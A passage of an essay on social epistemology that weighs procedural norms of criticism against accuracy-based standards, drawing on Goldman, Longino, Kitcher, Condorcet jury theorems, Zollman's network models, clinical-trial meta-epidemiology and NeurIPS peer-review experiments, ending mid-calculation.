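In *Social Epistemology*, Alvin Goldman (1999) argues for veritism, the view that a social practice is intellectually good if, on average, it increases the true belief of the people who use it. He thinks agreement has no intellectual value in itself, and remarks that a consensus that the earth is flat would be no great achievement.

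Goldman measures true belief by degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. If someone's confidence in a true statement rises from 0.40 to 0.80, she has gained 0.40. The same rise in her confidence in a false statement would be a loss. Suppose that before Ruth started circulating her drafts, her confidence in the true answer to each of ten questions was 0.60. After she circulates them, her confidence rises to 0.80 on eight of the questions, but her colleagues persuade her to lower it to 0.30 on the other two. Her average rises from 0.60 to 0.70, so the practice is good by Goldman's measure even though it misled her twice.

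Goldman and Moshe Shaked proved that one practice always has a positive expected effect. Someone who is not already certain sees a piece of evidence and updates her confidence by Bayes' rule. If she knows how often that evidence appears when the hypothesis is true and how often when it is false, and the two frequencies differ, she can expect to end up more confident in the truth. For the cooperative, which knew that 80% of reliable forecasters and 40% of unreliable ones circulate drafts, a draft moves its confidence in Ruth from 0.50 to 0.67, and the absence of one moves it to 0.25. Its expected confidence in the truth about her is therefore

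if she is reliable: 0.8 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0.25 ≈ 0.58

if she is unreliable: 0.4 × 0.33 + 0.6 × 0.75 ≈ 0.58

Either way it rises from 0.50 to 0.58. But suppose 90% of unreliable forecasters have started circulating drafts and the cooperative still believes the figure is 40%. The second line then falls to 0.38 and the average of the two lines is 0.48, which is below 0.50, so the cooperative would have done better to ignore the drafts. The proof therefore helps only those who already have good data on how the evidence relates to the truth.

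A related measure is reliability, which Goldman defined in 1987 as the ratio of truths to all the beliefs a practice would foster. Niiniluoto cites this definition in *Social Aspects of Scientific Knowledge* and points out that scientists want informative truths, not just any truths. A forecaster who predicted only that wheat would have a price would have a perfect ratio. Niiniluoto prefers to measure how close a theory comes to the whole truth about its subject, so that a bold theory with a small error can score higher than a trivial one with none.

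Under Philip Kitcher's external standard, from his 1993 book *The Advancement of Science*, a scientist changes her mind rationally if, roughly, the process that led her to do so has a success ratio at least as high as those of the alternatives. The standard is external because it concerns how well the process works, whether or not she can tell. In *The Third Way* (2002), Kitcher takes the wider position that scientists are right to adopt rules of method because following them reliably produces true beliefs, and that some of these rules govern how scientists deal with one another. Longino's norms could be rules of this kind, and their justification would then depend on their results.

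Miriam Solomon, who studied the medical consensus conferences, also looks at results, but at those of the whole community. *A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology* (Wray 1999) reports her view that a community is rational to the extent that it selects theories with more empirical success than the available alternatives. On this view, its members need not reason well, or even know that the community is doing well. Her 2001 book *Social Empiricism* adds that, during periods of disagreement, rationality also depends on how biases are distributed across the competing theories. These biases include ambition, loyalty and rivalry, which all influence which theory a scientist works on. Researchers who ignore every objection would do badly on uptake of criticism, but by Solomon's standard their stubbornness might be useful if it kept them working on a promising theory that everyone else had abandoned.

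Wray objects that nobody can aim at rationality in Solomon's sense, because people learn which theory was more successful only afterwards, whereas a scientist can ask herself today whether she has answered her critics. This is a fair complaint about the standard as a guide to action. But a standard can still be useful if people can apply it only in retrospect, as the cooperative does with harvest prices. Wray's objection has more force when a theory's success or failure will take fifty years to show.

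### When the procedure is part of the result

On the constitutive view, the procedure is part of what makes a result knowledge. The argument for it starts from the fact that people can be right by luck. If Martin tosses a coin and correctly announces that wheat will be expensive, few people would say he knew it. John Dewey wrote in 1927 that even true conclusions count as science because of the methods people used to reach them. Goldman often uses "knowledge" in a weak sense that means only true belief, so part of his disagreement with Longino is about what the word means. He can also fault the coin toss without appealing to social norms, because tossing coins is an unreliable way to form beliefs.

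Longino has a further reason for bringing in the norms. Kitcher had accused her of relativism, on the ground that she identified truth with what a community accepts. Wray replies that she does not. On his reading, she keeps the distinction between knowledge and mere opinion but draws it by a social standard, so that knowledge is the outcome of people interacting through the right processes. Knowledge does not have to be true, partly because scientists express much of what they know in models, such as sets of equations or the wire-and-plastic model of DNA, and models cannot be true or false. According to Wray, a model counts as knowledge because it has withstood criticism from a variety of perspectives and helps people pursue practical projects successfully.

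Two things weaken this argument. First, Kitcher points out that the claim that a model fits the world in certain respects and to a certain degree is itself true or false. Second, practical success doesn't depend on procedure. A bridge designed with the help of a model stands or falls regardless of who had the chance to object to the model. Kitcher reads Longino as holding, in her 2002 book, that scientists seek representations that conform to reality, as a good map does. The map's users decide what it shows and how precisely, but the rivers still have to be in the right place. On this reading, meeting the norms is necessary but not sufficient for scientific knowledge.

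In *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* (2008), Fabienne Peter reads Longino more radically, as defining knowledge entirely by the process that produces it. Peter herself is writing about democratic decisions, which she argues are legitimate if they result from deliberation under conditions of political and epistemic fairness. Longino's norms are her example of the epistemic conditions. Her account resembles the case of bets because it doesn't appeal to a correct outcome independent of the procedure.

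As Peter describes it, David Estlund's epistemic proceduralism treats democratic decisions like trial verdicts. Estlund requires a procedure to be recognisably democratic, and he thinks society should choose whichever such procedure is best, or close to best, at finding the correct decision. A decision made this way can be legitimate even if it is mistaken, just as a verdict can be binding even if the jury got it wrong.

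Peter's main objection to keeping the idea of a correct answer is that it makes people who go on disagreeing look merely mistaken, when their dissent may bring out things that nobody yet understands well. Estlund can accept much of this, since he also thinks that more minds bring more relevant reasons into a discussion. Peter answers that he values diversity only as a means to correct decisions. He does, but this is a weakness only if diversity also matters for other reasons. In politics it arguably does, because citizens reasonably disagree about what a good outcome would be, and taking part in the decision is one way of having their aims respected. The price of wheat raises no such problem, and a committee can't set it by voting, as a parliament can set a binding tax rate by following the proper procedure.

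### What Kitcher and Longino still disagreed about

In 2002, Kitcher and Longino discussed each other's new books in *Philosophy of Science*. By then Kitcher had given up an assumption Longino had criticised, that science aims at a single, complete and true account of nature. He agreed that scientists look for truths that matter to people, and that people's interests change. In *Reply to Helen Longino* (Kitcher, 2002), he says their most significant remaining dispute is whether two accurate accounts of the same thing can contradict each other.

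Longino wanted to allow for accurate accounts that conflict with each other, but Kitcher did not. Kitcher granted that scientists often accept inconsistent theories for a time. Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons jump between shells, conflicted with classical electromagnetic theory, but physicists took the conflict as a reason to do more research. Other apparent contradictions disappear when people state the claims fully. An ant colony is like a single organism in some respects and like a collection of organisms in others, and both statements can be true. Kitcher asked for a clear example of accurate accounts that really conflict, and said that no one, including Longino, had supplied one.

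The dispute affects what it means to measure accuracy. If Kitcher is right, two sound answer keys may cover different questions, but they can't give conflicting answers to the same precisely stated question. If Longino is right, a claim could be correct by one sound key and incorrect by another, and a system's reliability would depend on which key the examiner used. Until someone produces the example Kitcher asked for, it seems reasonable to expect sound keys to agree, and to treat a conflict between two keys as a sign that one is wrong or that the question is vague.

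Kitcher also argued that Longino had conflated two reasons for admitting more people to scientific discussion. The first, which he named after John Stuart Mill, is that scientists may miss the correct hypothesis because the people likely to think of it are absent. Until the 1970s, studies of dominance among primates concentrated on aggression between males. When women entered the field in large numbers, they showed that apparently subordinate males could father many offspring by befriending females. The second reason is that even if scientists accept only correct hypotheses, those hypotheses may serve the concerns of only a few people. Kitcher cited the "10/90 gap" in medicine, in which a tenth of the world's research resources goes to diseases that make up nine-tenths of the burden, and complained that research on hair loss attracts more investment than a tuberculosis vaccine.

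Equal standing in discussion may therefore be a proxy for accuracy in primatology, where one can ask whether wider membership led to better hypotheses. In medicine, it can instead help reveal neglected diseases. Measuring accuracy would not reveal them, because every paper on hair loss could be correct while researchers neglected tuberculosis. So even a thorough veritist has a reason to keep this procedural criterion in medicine, however well accuracy can be measured.

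### Can a community meet every norm and be wrong?

Suppose two weather societies both satisfy Longino's norms in full. They publish their methods, answer every critic and correct their mistakes. Each gets all its thermometers from one maker, and one society's thermometers read two degrees too high, which nobody has been able to detect. If procedure alone made their results knowledge, both societies would know the temperature even though one has it wrong, which is hard to believe. Wray's version of Longino's view avoids this conclusion, because farmers who rely on the faulty readings will fail to protect their crops from frost. But it then distinguishes the two societies by the farmers' success rather than by procedure.

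The example also raises the question of why a community should adopt these norms and not others. Estlund asks a similar question of people who value democratic discussion only for its fairness, since flipping a coin could be just as fair. Peter replies that people form their preferences, set the agenda, and learn from one another through discussion. She is right that a coin can't replace this, but it is hard to explain what learning is without distinguishing between improving one's view and merely changing it.

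Wray has the same difficulty answering another critic, Louise Antony, who warned that contact with other people can strengthen a person's biases as well as weaken them. He replies that Longino distinguishes social factors that make criticism possible from mere preferences, and counts the first as better. He cites the sociologist Joseph Ben-David's work on decentralised academic systems, whose scientists respond more readily to criticism and new ideas, as evidence that social arrangements can be better or worse for inquiry. This evidence doesn't answer Antony if "better" just means more responsive to criticism. But if it means that these scientists get more things right, Wray is using the veritist's standard to defend the norms.

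### Can anyone apply a standard of truth?

Veritists also have a problem, because they have to rely on other procedures to test a procedure. As Niiniluoto says, people have no direct access to whether a statement is true, and for fallibilists, who think that any belief could turn out to be wrong, the best indicator is the judgement of the scientific community. For example, OpenAI needed experienced engineers to find out whether its programming tests were sound. Goldman describes a similar regress for a jury that must choose between two scientific witnesses. The jury could ask an expert on experts, but would then have to decide whether to trust that person.

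The regress might seem to show that nobody can justify a method. Galileo defended his astronomy with what he saw through a telescope, and Cardinal Bellarmine appealed to Scripture. Each would defend his method by using it. Relativists conclude that neither method is objectively better. Goldman (2009), in a later essay also called *Social Epistemology*, replies that when relativists call circular justifications illegitimate, they assume a fact about which arguments are legitimate, while denying that there are such facts. This reply works against a relativist, but it doesn't help someone who believes that one method is better and doesn't know which.

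She can use one method to check another. If a telescope shows a distant ship, she can wait for the ship to reach the harbour and look at it with the naked eye. Both methods rely on procedures, but they are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. Some checks also need very little expertise. Anyone who can read can look up the price of wheat on the day of the harvest. Needing a procedure to discover the price doesn't mean that the procedure determines the price.

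Proceduralists also face the regress. Whether a community meets the norms is a question of fact. Someone has to judge whether critics received adequate answers, and that judgment can be wrong. If lacking direct access to the truth rules out a standard of accuracy, it also rules out a standard of good procedure.

### What becomes of the word "proxy"

For a veritist, procedural criteria are only proxies for accuracy. She can validate them on cases with known answers, and should give them up when something else predicts accuracy better. Suppose Ruth and Martin have now each made 300 forecasts, and Ruth got 240 right and Martin 270. If they answered comparable questions, and the next ones will be similar, the cooperative should hire Martin. It might still ask him for his reasons, because they could help it notice when conditions have changed and his record no longer applies. But it would ask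 for the sake of accuracy, and would stop if the reasons didn't help.

On the constitutive reading, meeting the criteria is part of what makes a result knowledge, just as winning the most votes is part of what makes someone the winner of an election. Martin's forecasts may be useful, but however well they score, they are not scientific knowledge until he submits them to criticism. A study that found no link between open criticism and accuracy would not count against including the criteria in the definition. For the same reason, however, meeting them gives no assurance of accuracy. A farmer deciding whether to plant wheat needs the same validation study whether he accepts Longino's definition or Goldman's, because in either case he is using the criteria as a proxy for accuracy.

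Some people have to answer to others for relying on a forecast. If the cooperative were a public water board that used drought forecasts to decide whose water to cut off, the affected farmers could reasonably demand reasons they could contest. Estlund holds that nobody may rule merely because he is wise, unless all reasonable citizens actually accept him as their authority. The same goes for Martin, since making thirty more correct forecasts than Ruth would not give the farmers any reasons they could contest.

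## Do criticism and equal authority lead groups to the truth in formal models?

Validating a procedural criterion requires cases with known answers, which are often scarce. A mathematical model provides them, because the modeller decides what the truth is and can calculate how often a group finds it. A model can show what a community would have to be like for equal authority or open communication to make it more accurate, but not that Longino's norms work in real communities. An outsider can sometimes check whether a real community meets the model's conditions.

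### Eleven judges and a majority vote

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the oldest of these models in 1785. A group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct whatever the group decides. Condorcet assumed that every judge has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that the judges' errors are independent, so learning that one judge is wrong doesn't make another's error more likely. According to his jury theorem, under these assumptions, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

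Suppose eleven judges are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least six of them are. If C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of eleven, the probability is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11, ≈ 0.75

Three such judges would be right 65% of the time, and 101 of them about 98%. But eleven judges who are each right 40% of the time would be right only 25% of the time as a group, so giving everyone a vote helps only if people do better than chance on the question at hand. In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that people who learn that they do worse than chance can reverse their judgments. But to learn this, people would need some questions with known answers.

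### Judges who read the same file

Judges' votes are often not independent, even when the judges never speak to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists several influences that can affect all their votes, including shared evidence, a shared method and a hot room. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that Condorcet's independence assumption often fails for such reasons, arguably in every courtroom and on many expert panels.

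A simple formula gives a rough idea of the damage. Let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. If a single vote has variance σ², the average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. With correlation ρ between each pair, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The n judges therefore carry about as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

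effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For eleven judges and a correlation ρ of 0.3, the effective number of judges is 11/4, or 2.75. Recruiting more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, about 3.3 here.

The majority's accuracy also depends on where the correlation comes from. Suppose that in two-thirds of cases the evidence points towards the truth and each judge is right 80% of the time, while in the other third it is misleading and each is right only 20% of the time. Every judge is still right 60% of the time overall, and their errors have a correlation of one-third. A majority of eleven is right 66% of the time, compared with 75% if their errors were independent. Adding more judges could not raise this above 67%, because a large group is almost always wrong when the evidence misleads.

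Suppose instead that the judges all copy one colleague in a third of cases and judge independently in the rest. The correlation is again one-third, but the majority is right 70% of the time with eleven judges and 87% with a very large group. So an observer can't work out the majority's accuracy from the correlation alone. She also needs to know how often the shared influence misleads people, which she can't learn by watching them vote.

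Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem for judges who share their circumstances. It requires only that the judges be 70% accurate at least as often as they are 30% accurate, and likewise for every other pair of accuracy levels equally far above and below 50%. Larger groups still do better, but they don't become infallible if the circumstances sometimes mislead. They also describe a model in which each judge follows an opinion leader with a fixed probability. If the judges are right 60% of the time, even an enormous group stays fallible once that probability reaches one in six, because the group can no longer count on outvoting a leader who is wrong.

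These results need not count against Longino's first norm. People who criticise one another's reasoning end up with the same evidence, but Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that discussion should also make each judge more accurate. If it raises each of eleven judges from 60% to 80% accuracy but leaves them in complete agreement, the group is right 80% of the time, compared with 75% if they had voted in isolation. An outsider should still treat the eleven matching verdicts as one verdict that is 80% likely to be right. The same caution applies when several language models give the same answer.

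### One good judge among five

Condorcet gave all his judges the same ability, so his theorem can't show whether equal authority is a good idea when abilities differ. Take one judge who is right 90% of the time and four who are right 60% of the time, all independent. If the best judge is right, at least two of the other four must also be right, which happens 82% of the time. If she is wrong, at least three of them must be right, which happens 48% of the time. The majority's accuracy is therefore

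0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.48 ≈ 0.79

The group would be more accurate if its best judge decided alone. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that adding weaker judges can even push a growing group's accuracy towards that of a coin toss, if each new member is sufficiently less able than the last.

The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best voting rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). If p is a judge's probability of being right, her vote should have the weight

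w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The group adds up the weights on each side and picks the side with the larger total. This is Bayes' rule applied to votes, because a vote from a judge who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds on her option by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Four such judges who agree multiply the odds by about 5, but the best judge, who is right 90% of the time, multiplies them by 9 in the other direction. Each judge's weight is the natural logarithm of her multiplier, which is 2.20 for the best judge and 0.41 for each of the four, so it would take six judges like them to overrule her. A judge who is right half the time gets no weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight.

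*The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* states that the proof applies to people who share the same aims, vote independently and have known abilities. A group that can't check its members' answers doesn't know their abilities. If it has no information that distinguishes one member from another, the best it can do is count their votes equally. This is the models' strongest argument for starting with equal authority.

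If the group in the example picks one of the five judges at random and follows her, it will be right 66% of the time, compared with 79% for majority voting. To beat the majority by following one person, it must pick the best judge more than 62% of the time. A university degree or a confident manner may not identify her that reliably. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) found that, under certain assumptions about how expertise is distributed, following the most expert member is far more likely than majority voting to be the optimal rule, especially on large panels. That is a reason to look for the most expert member, but following her still requires the group to identify her.

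A short record can be enough to justify following one judge instead of the majority. Suppose the group has checked ten of one judge's past answers and nine were right. The best judge would produce this record 39% of the time and each of the others 4% of the time, so the probability that this judge is the best one rises from 20% to about 71%. Following her gives an accuracy of 81%, slightly better than the majority's. In these models, equal authority is therefore best only until the group has modest evidence about who is usually right, provided that the checked questions resemble the unchecked ones. Unlike Longino's norm, the optimal rule would take authority away from people who answer every critic but are usually wrong.

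Authority also depends on who listens to whom. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025) reviews models in which people repeatedly adjust their opinions towards those of their contacts. If everyone is equally reliable at the start, the most accurate majorities form when everyone has the same number of contacts. If reliability differs, the more reliable people should have more contacts. Laboratory experiments have confirmed part of this, with group estimates leaning towards the initial guesses of the best-connected people.

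### How much should researchers tell one another?

Suppose judges announce their verdicts in turn, and each hears the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. Each judge has private evidence that points the right way 60% of the time. If the first two agree, the third should join them even if her own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Her verdict then adds no information, so every later judge is in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third judge is in the same position as the first. Both judges in a pair are right with probability 0.36 and both are wrong with probability 0.16, so a long line of judges settles on the truth 0.36/0.52, or 69%, of the time. If 101 judges voted by secret ballot instead, the majority would be right 98% of the time.

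The judges in the line can go wrong, even though none of them reasons badly, because they share their verdicts but not their evidence. If each had also shown the others her evidence, the last judge could have weighed all of it. This supports the kind of criticism Longino wants, in which people examine one another's data and assumptions. It also suggests that an auditor should ask whether panel members saw one another's reasons or only their conclusions.

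Sharing evidence can also do harm if people's beliefs determine what they investigate, as Kevin Zollman showed in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In its opening example, four medical researchers give probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that a new treatment is better than the old one. Only the two who favour the new treatment test it. It is better, but both tests happen to come out slightly against it, each with a result that is 1.5 times as likely if the treatment is worse. After all four see both results, even the most optimistic researcher's probability falls to 0.46, so nobody tests the treatment again or discovers the mistake. If she had seen only her own result, her probability would have been 0.56 and she would have run another test.

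Zollman's full model, which he took from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, repeats this process over many rounds. Everyone knows that the old option succeeds half the time, but nobody knows whether the new one succeeds slightly more or slightly less often. Researchers start with random degrees of belief that the new option is better. In each round, they use the option they think is better, see their own results and those of the researchers they are linked to, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A run ends when everyone has abandoned the new option, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

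Zollman compared several networks of researchers, running each simulation 10,000 times with the new option set to be better. In a cycle, each researcher sees the results of two neighbours, while in a complete network everyone sees everyone's. Researchers in the cycle settled on the better option more often than those in the complete network at every group size he studied, though they took longer. In a cycle, only the neighbours see a few unlucky results, so somebody elsewhere usually keeps testing the new option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this work to peptic ulcers. Researchers dropped the hypothesis that bacteria cause them and blamed acid, until a new staining method showed the bacteria. If the acid hypothesis had spread more slowly, the bacterial hypothesis might have survived long enough to gather support.

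The effect is fragile. In Zollman's simulations the new option succeeded 50.1% of the time, barely better than the old one. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tests the model with a wider range of settings. For ten researchers making 1,000 trials each per round, the cycle's advantage fell below 2% when the new option succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups also gained little from the cycle. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the cycle found the better option in 100% of runs and the complete network in 99.12%. But the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

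Less communication therefore helps only when learning is hard, because the group is small, each round produces little data, or the options are nearly equal. Outsiders will also struggle to check claims in these situations, so the effect can't be dismissed here. Rosenstock and colleagues argue that such groups have better remedies than hiding good data from one another. Some researchers can keep exploring the option that looks worse, or the community can agree on how much evidence it needs before it drops a hypothesis. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, the complete network does better than the cycle if researchers often try the option they don't favour. In a 2016 preprint, Rosenstock and colleagues called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation", but the published abstract omits that judgment.

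### People who get stuck in different places

In Zollman's model, temporary disagreement among its members protects the group. Lu Hong and Scott Page made a broader claim for diversity in 2004. They proved that, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen group of problem solvers outperforms a group of the best individuals.

For example, say four possible designs for a pump, W, X, Y and Z, are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 points. Ann can improve W or X to Y, but no further. Ben can only improve Y to Z. Averaged over the four starting points, Ann scores 2.25 alone and Ben scores 1.75. Two people who think exactly like Ann still score 2.25, because they get stuck in the same place. Ann and Ben together always reach Z and score 3.

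Hong and Page's proof works in much the same way. They assume that no single person always finds the best solution, that one type of person is better than all the others, and that for every inferior solution, somebody can improve it. If the pool of candidates is large enough, the top scorers are all copies of the best type, while a large random group includes people who can improve on any solution short of the best.

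The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem has little content beyond its assumptions. If somebody can always improve on a solution, it is no surprise that a group containing every type of person finds the best one. She also denied that the result supports claims about diversity in real institutions. The example supports her main point. If Carl, who thinks differently from Ann but can't improve any design, replaces Ben, the team scores 2.25 again. Ben helps because he can do something Ann can't, and a theorem can't show how often an outsider will have such an ability.

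A more important limit here is that the theorem assumes its problem solvers can all tell when one solution is better than another. If Ann and Ben couldn't see that Z beats Y, they would have no reason to adopt Ben's change. The model fits a search for a mathematical proof or a faster program, where people can often recognise a better answer once somebody proposes it. It gives much less support for inclusion on a panel that forecasts sea levels, whose members can't test each suggestion as it comes up.

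### A researcher whose reports never change

Everyone in Zollman's model reports honestly. In 2015, Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner added agents who ignore evidence and try to sway the community towards their own view. A scientist whose employer sells the worse treatment might behave this way. According to Rosenstock and colleagues, well-connected networks did better than sparse ones in this setting, the opposite of Zollman's result.

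Simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose one of ten researchers is biased and the other nine all test the new option. Suppose also that an honest report moves a reader's belief one step towards the truth on average, and the biased researcher's report moves it three steps away. In a cycle, her neighbour sees his own results, one other honest report and her biased one, so he moves one step away from the truth each round. In a complete network, he sees nine honest sets of results, including his own, and moves six steps towards the truth. Open communication protects him here because it dilutes her reports, but this would no longer be enough if she could publish ten times as much.

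Giving the biased researcher equal authority is clearly a mistake if the others can identify her. But they can't identify her just by her refusal to change her mind, because the stubborn researchers whom Rosenstock and colleagues recommend also hold on to their views. A stubborn researcher is useful as long as she keeps running real tests and reporting the results, because they will eventually expose her mistake, which the biased researcher's reports will never do. An observer needs the raw data or a register of all the trials to tell the two apart, and a community that punishes every refusal to yield may silence the useful researcher.

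### Which norms the models support

The models support open criticism when people share evidence as well as verdicts and somebody keeps testing the unpopular option. That support is strongest when some participants are biased, provided honest reports outnumber theirs. Equal authority is a reasonable starting point for a group that knows nothing about its members' accuracy, but the group should give it up as it gathers reliable records of that accuracy. The models also give some support to public standards, because an agreed minimum of evidence stops a community from dropping a good hypothesis after a few unlucky results.

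Most of these models assume uptake of criticism, so they provide little evidence about it. Zollman's researchers update correctly on every result they see, and Hong and Page's problem solvers accept every improvement. Whether real scientists do so is an empirical question. Rosenstock and colleagues think network models of this kind show what might happen in a real community, but warn that nobody knows which communities resemble which model.

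Condorcet's theorem favours adding voices only if the members do better than chance, and in the later models with shared evidence, the accuracy of even a very large group is limited by how often that evidence misleads its members. An observer can't learn from procedure alone whether a panel's members do better than chance or how often their shared evidence misleads them, though she can learn who was allowed to speak and whether members saw one another's data.

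## Where scientific results were later checked, had good procedure predicted accuracy?

Zollman's simulated researchers take account of every result they see because he programmed them to. Real scientists vary in how well they follow good procedure, and researchers in medicine, machine learning and psychology have tried to find out whether the careful ones are right more often. They seldom had ground truth to work with. The true effect of a drug is unknown, so medical researchers compare weakly designed trials with better trials of the same drug. People who study peer review have used citation counts and deliberately planted errors, and psychologists have repeated one another's experiments.

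### Hiding who gets which treatment

In a randomised trial, chance decides whether a patient gets the new treatment or the alternative. Allocation concealment means the staff who enrol patients can't find out which treatment comes next. Without it, a doctor who knows the next patient will get the new drug can save that place for someone healthier. Blinding keeps patients, their carers or the people who judge the outcome from knowing who got which treatment. Readers can look for both of these procedural criteria in a trial's report.

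Schulz, Chalmers and colleagues (1995), in *Empirical evidence of bias*, tested these criteria on 250 trials of care in pregnancy and childbirth, drawn from 33 meta-analyses, which pool the results of trials of the same question. They measured a treatment's effect by the odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. Trials with inadequate concealment exaggerated the odds ratio by 41% compared with properly concealed trials, and trials that reported concealment unclearly exaggerated it by 30%. Trials without double-blinding exaggerated it by 17%.

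An exaggeration of 41% multiplies the odds ratio by 0.59. If 20% of patients have a complication with or without a treatment, then in an average trial with poor concealment the treatment would seem to reduce that to about 13%, a difference that might well be enough for hospitals to adopt it.

One criterion did not predict accuracy, as trials that had excluded patients after randomisation did not show larger effects. Schulz and colleagues thought incomplete reporting might explain this. If researchers exclude patients without reporting it, their trial rates better on this criterion than a trial with reported exclusions.

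Concealment still predicted accuracy in later research, but much more weakly. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) combined 41 studies of this kind and found that inadequate concealment multiplied the odds ratio by 0.92 (95% interval 0.88 to 0.97). In the example above, the useless treatment would seem to reduce complications from 20% to about 19%. Schulz, who also worked on the 2024 paper, had started with trials from a single field of medicine, which may have made concealment look more informative than it usually is. Corrections to trials in other fields based on the 1995 figure would probably have been far too large.

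### Two ways to test blinding

The evidence on blinding is harder to interpret. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) reports the MetaBLIND study, which compared blinded and unblinded trials within 142 meta-analyses covering 1,153 trials. The meta-analyses came from Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. For each comparison, the researchers divided the odds ratio in the unblinded trials by the odds ratio in the blinded ones, so a result below 1 means that unblinded trials exaggerate the benefit.

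They found no average difference between trials with and without blinding. Where observers judged subjective outcomes, such as a patient's score on a depression scale, the ratio was 1.01, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 1.18. Where patients reported their own outcomes, the ratio was 0.91, but its interval ran from 0.61 to 1.34. The estimates rose from 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes to 1.10 for the most subjective. This is slightly the opposite of what one would expect if blinding matters most for subjective outcomes, but the intervals overlap so much that it may mean nothing.

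Other researchers had tested blinding within individual trials and found very different results. In 51 trials, both blinded and unblinded assessors judged the outcomes. For subjective outcomes, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. Another 12 trials randomly assigned patients to a blinded or an unblinded part. In trials of complementary medicine where patients reported their own outcomes, the unblinded parts exaggerated the effect by 0.56 standard deviations, more than the effect of many real treatments.

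Both results can be right, because unblinded trials also differ from blinded ones in other ways. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that unblinded trials may more often be practical ones, which admit all kinds of patients and don't make sure that everyone takes the treatment, so the treatment would have a smaller effect. If the true odds ratio is 0.70 in the strict, blinded trials and 0.875 in the practical ones, and lack of blinding exaggerates the practical result by 20%, both kinds of trial will show an odds ratio of 0.70. A comparison within one trial avoids this problem because the two groups of assessors look at the same patients. But few trials have this design, so nobody knows how far their results apply to other trials.

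Despite its unexpected result, MetaBLIND still advised researchers to keep blinding their trials. This advice seems sound, because its intervals were wide enough to include considerable bias and comparisons within trials are better evidence that blinding itself makes the difference. Wang and colleagues, who included comparisons both between and within trials, concluded with high certainty that unblinded assessors exaggerate subjective outcomes, with a ratio of 0.69. For patients who report their own outcomes, the ratio was 0.36, though with less certainty. The effect of blinding on other outcomes remained uncertain. Blinding therefore matters a great deal when judging whether a painkiller works, but is less of a concern when the outcome is death.

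Comparing different trials can help a reader choose which ones to trust, but only a comparison within trials can show whether imposing a procedure improves the results. The same question arose about forecasters whose contract requires them to circulate drafts.

### Why a total score can mislead

A trial can meet one criterion and fail another, so some reviewers used scales that combined the criteria into a single score. By the late 1990s, they had many such scales to choose from. In 1999, researchers applied 25 of them to the same 17 trials, which compared two forms of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots after surgery. With each scale, they divided the trials into high and low quality and checked whether the newer form worked better in each group.

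Whether high-quality trials favoured the newer drug depended on the scale used to rate quality. On six scales, only the low-quality trials favoured it, so a reader who trusted good procedure would have stayed with the old drug. On seven others, only the high-quality trials favoured it, and the same reader would have switched. The remaining 12 scales gave similar estimates for both groups. The total scores had no significant relation to the size of the effect.

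Only one criterion, whether the assessors knew who had received which drug, was significantly related to exaggerated results. Trials in which they knew overstated the newer drug's benefit by 35% on average, though the interval ran from 1% to 57%. Concealment and the handling of patients who dropped out showed no significant relation in these trials.

A total score can hide a fault that distorts a trial's result. On a ten-point scale with one point for blinded assessors, a trial that lacks them can score nine, while a trial that has them can score five because its report doesn't explain how the researchers chose the number of patients. The nine-point trial looks much better, but only its fault distorts the result. Totals also count overlapping criteria twice. In the MetaBLIND data, the odds that a trial reported blinded assessors were 75 times as high if it also reported blinded patients.

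The researchers recommended assessing each relevant criterion separately. Adding the criteria into a total score could work if the weights reflected how well each one predicts accuracy, just as Nitzan and Paroush weight judges by their accuracy. But the weights would have to vary with the outcome, because blinding matters more when the outcome is pain than when it is death. Anyone with the data to set these weights already knows more than she could learn from the total score.

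### The same paper before two committees

Peer review is the most familiar form of Longino's first norm, and NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested how much its peer review depends on luck. In 2014, the organisers sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed it, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted.

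The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with more papers and kept the reviewers from knowing which ones had a second committee. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. On average they accepted 22.7% of the papers, so committees that chose at random would have disagreed on

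2 × 0.227 × 0.773 ≈ 35%

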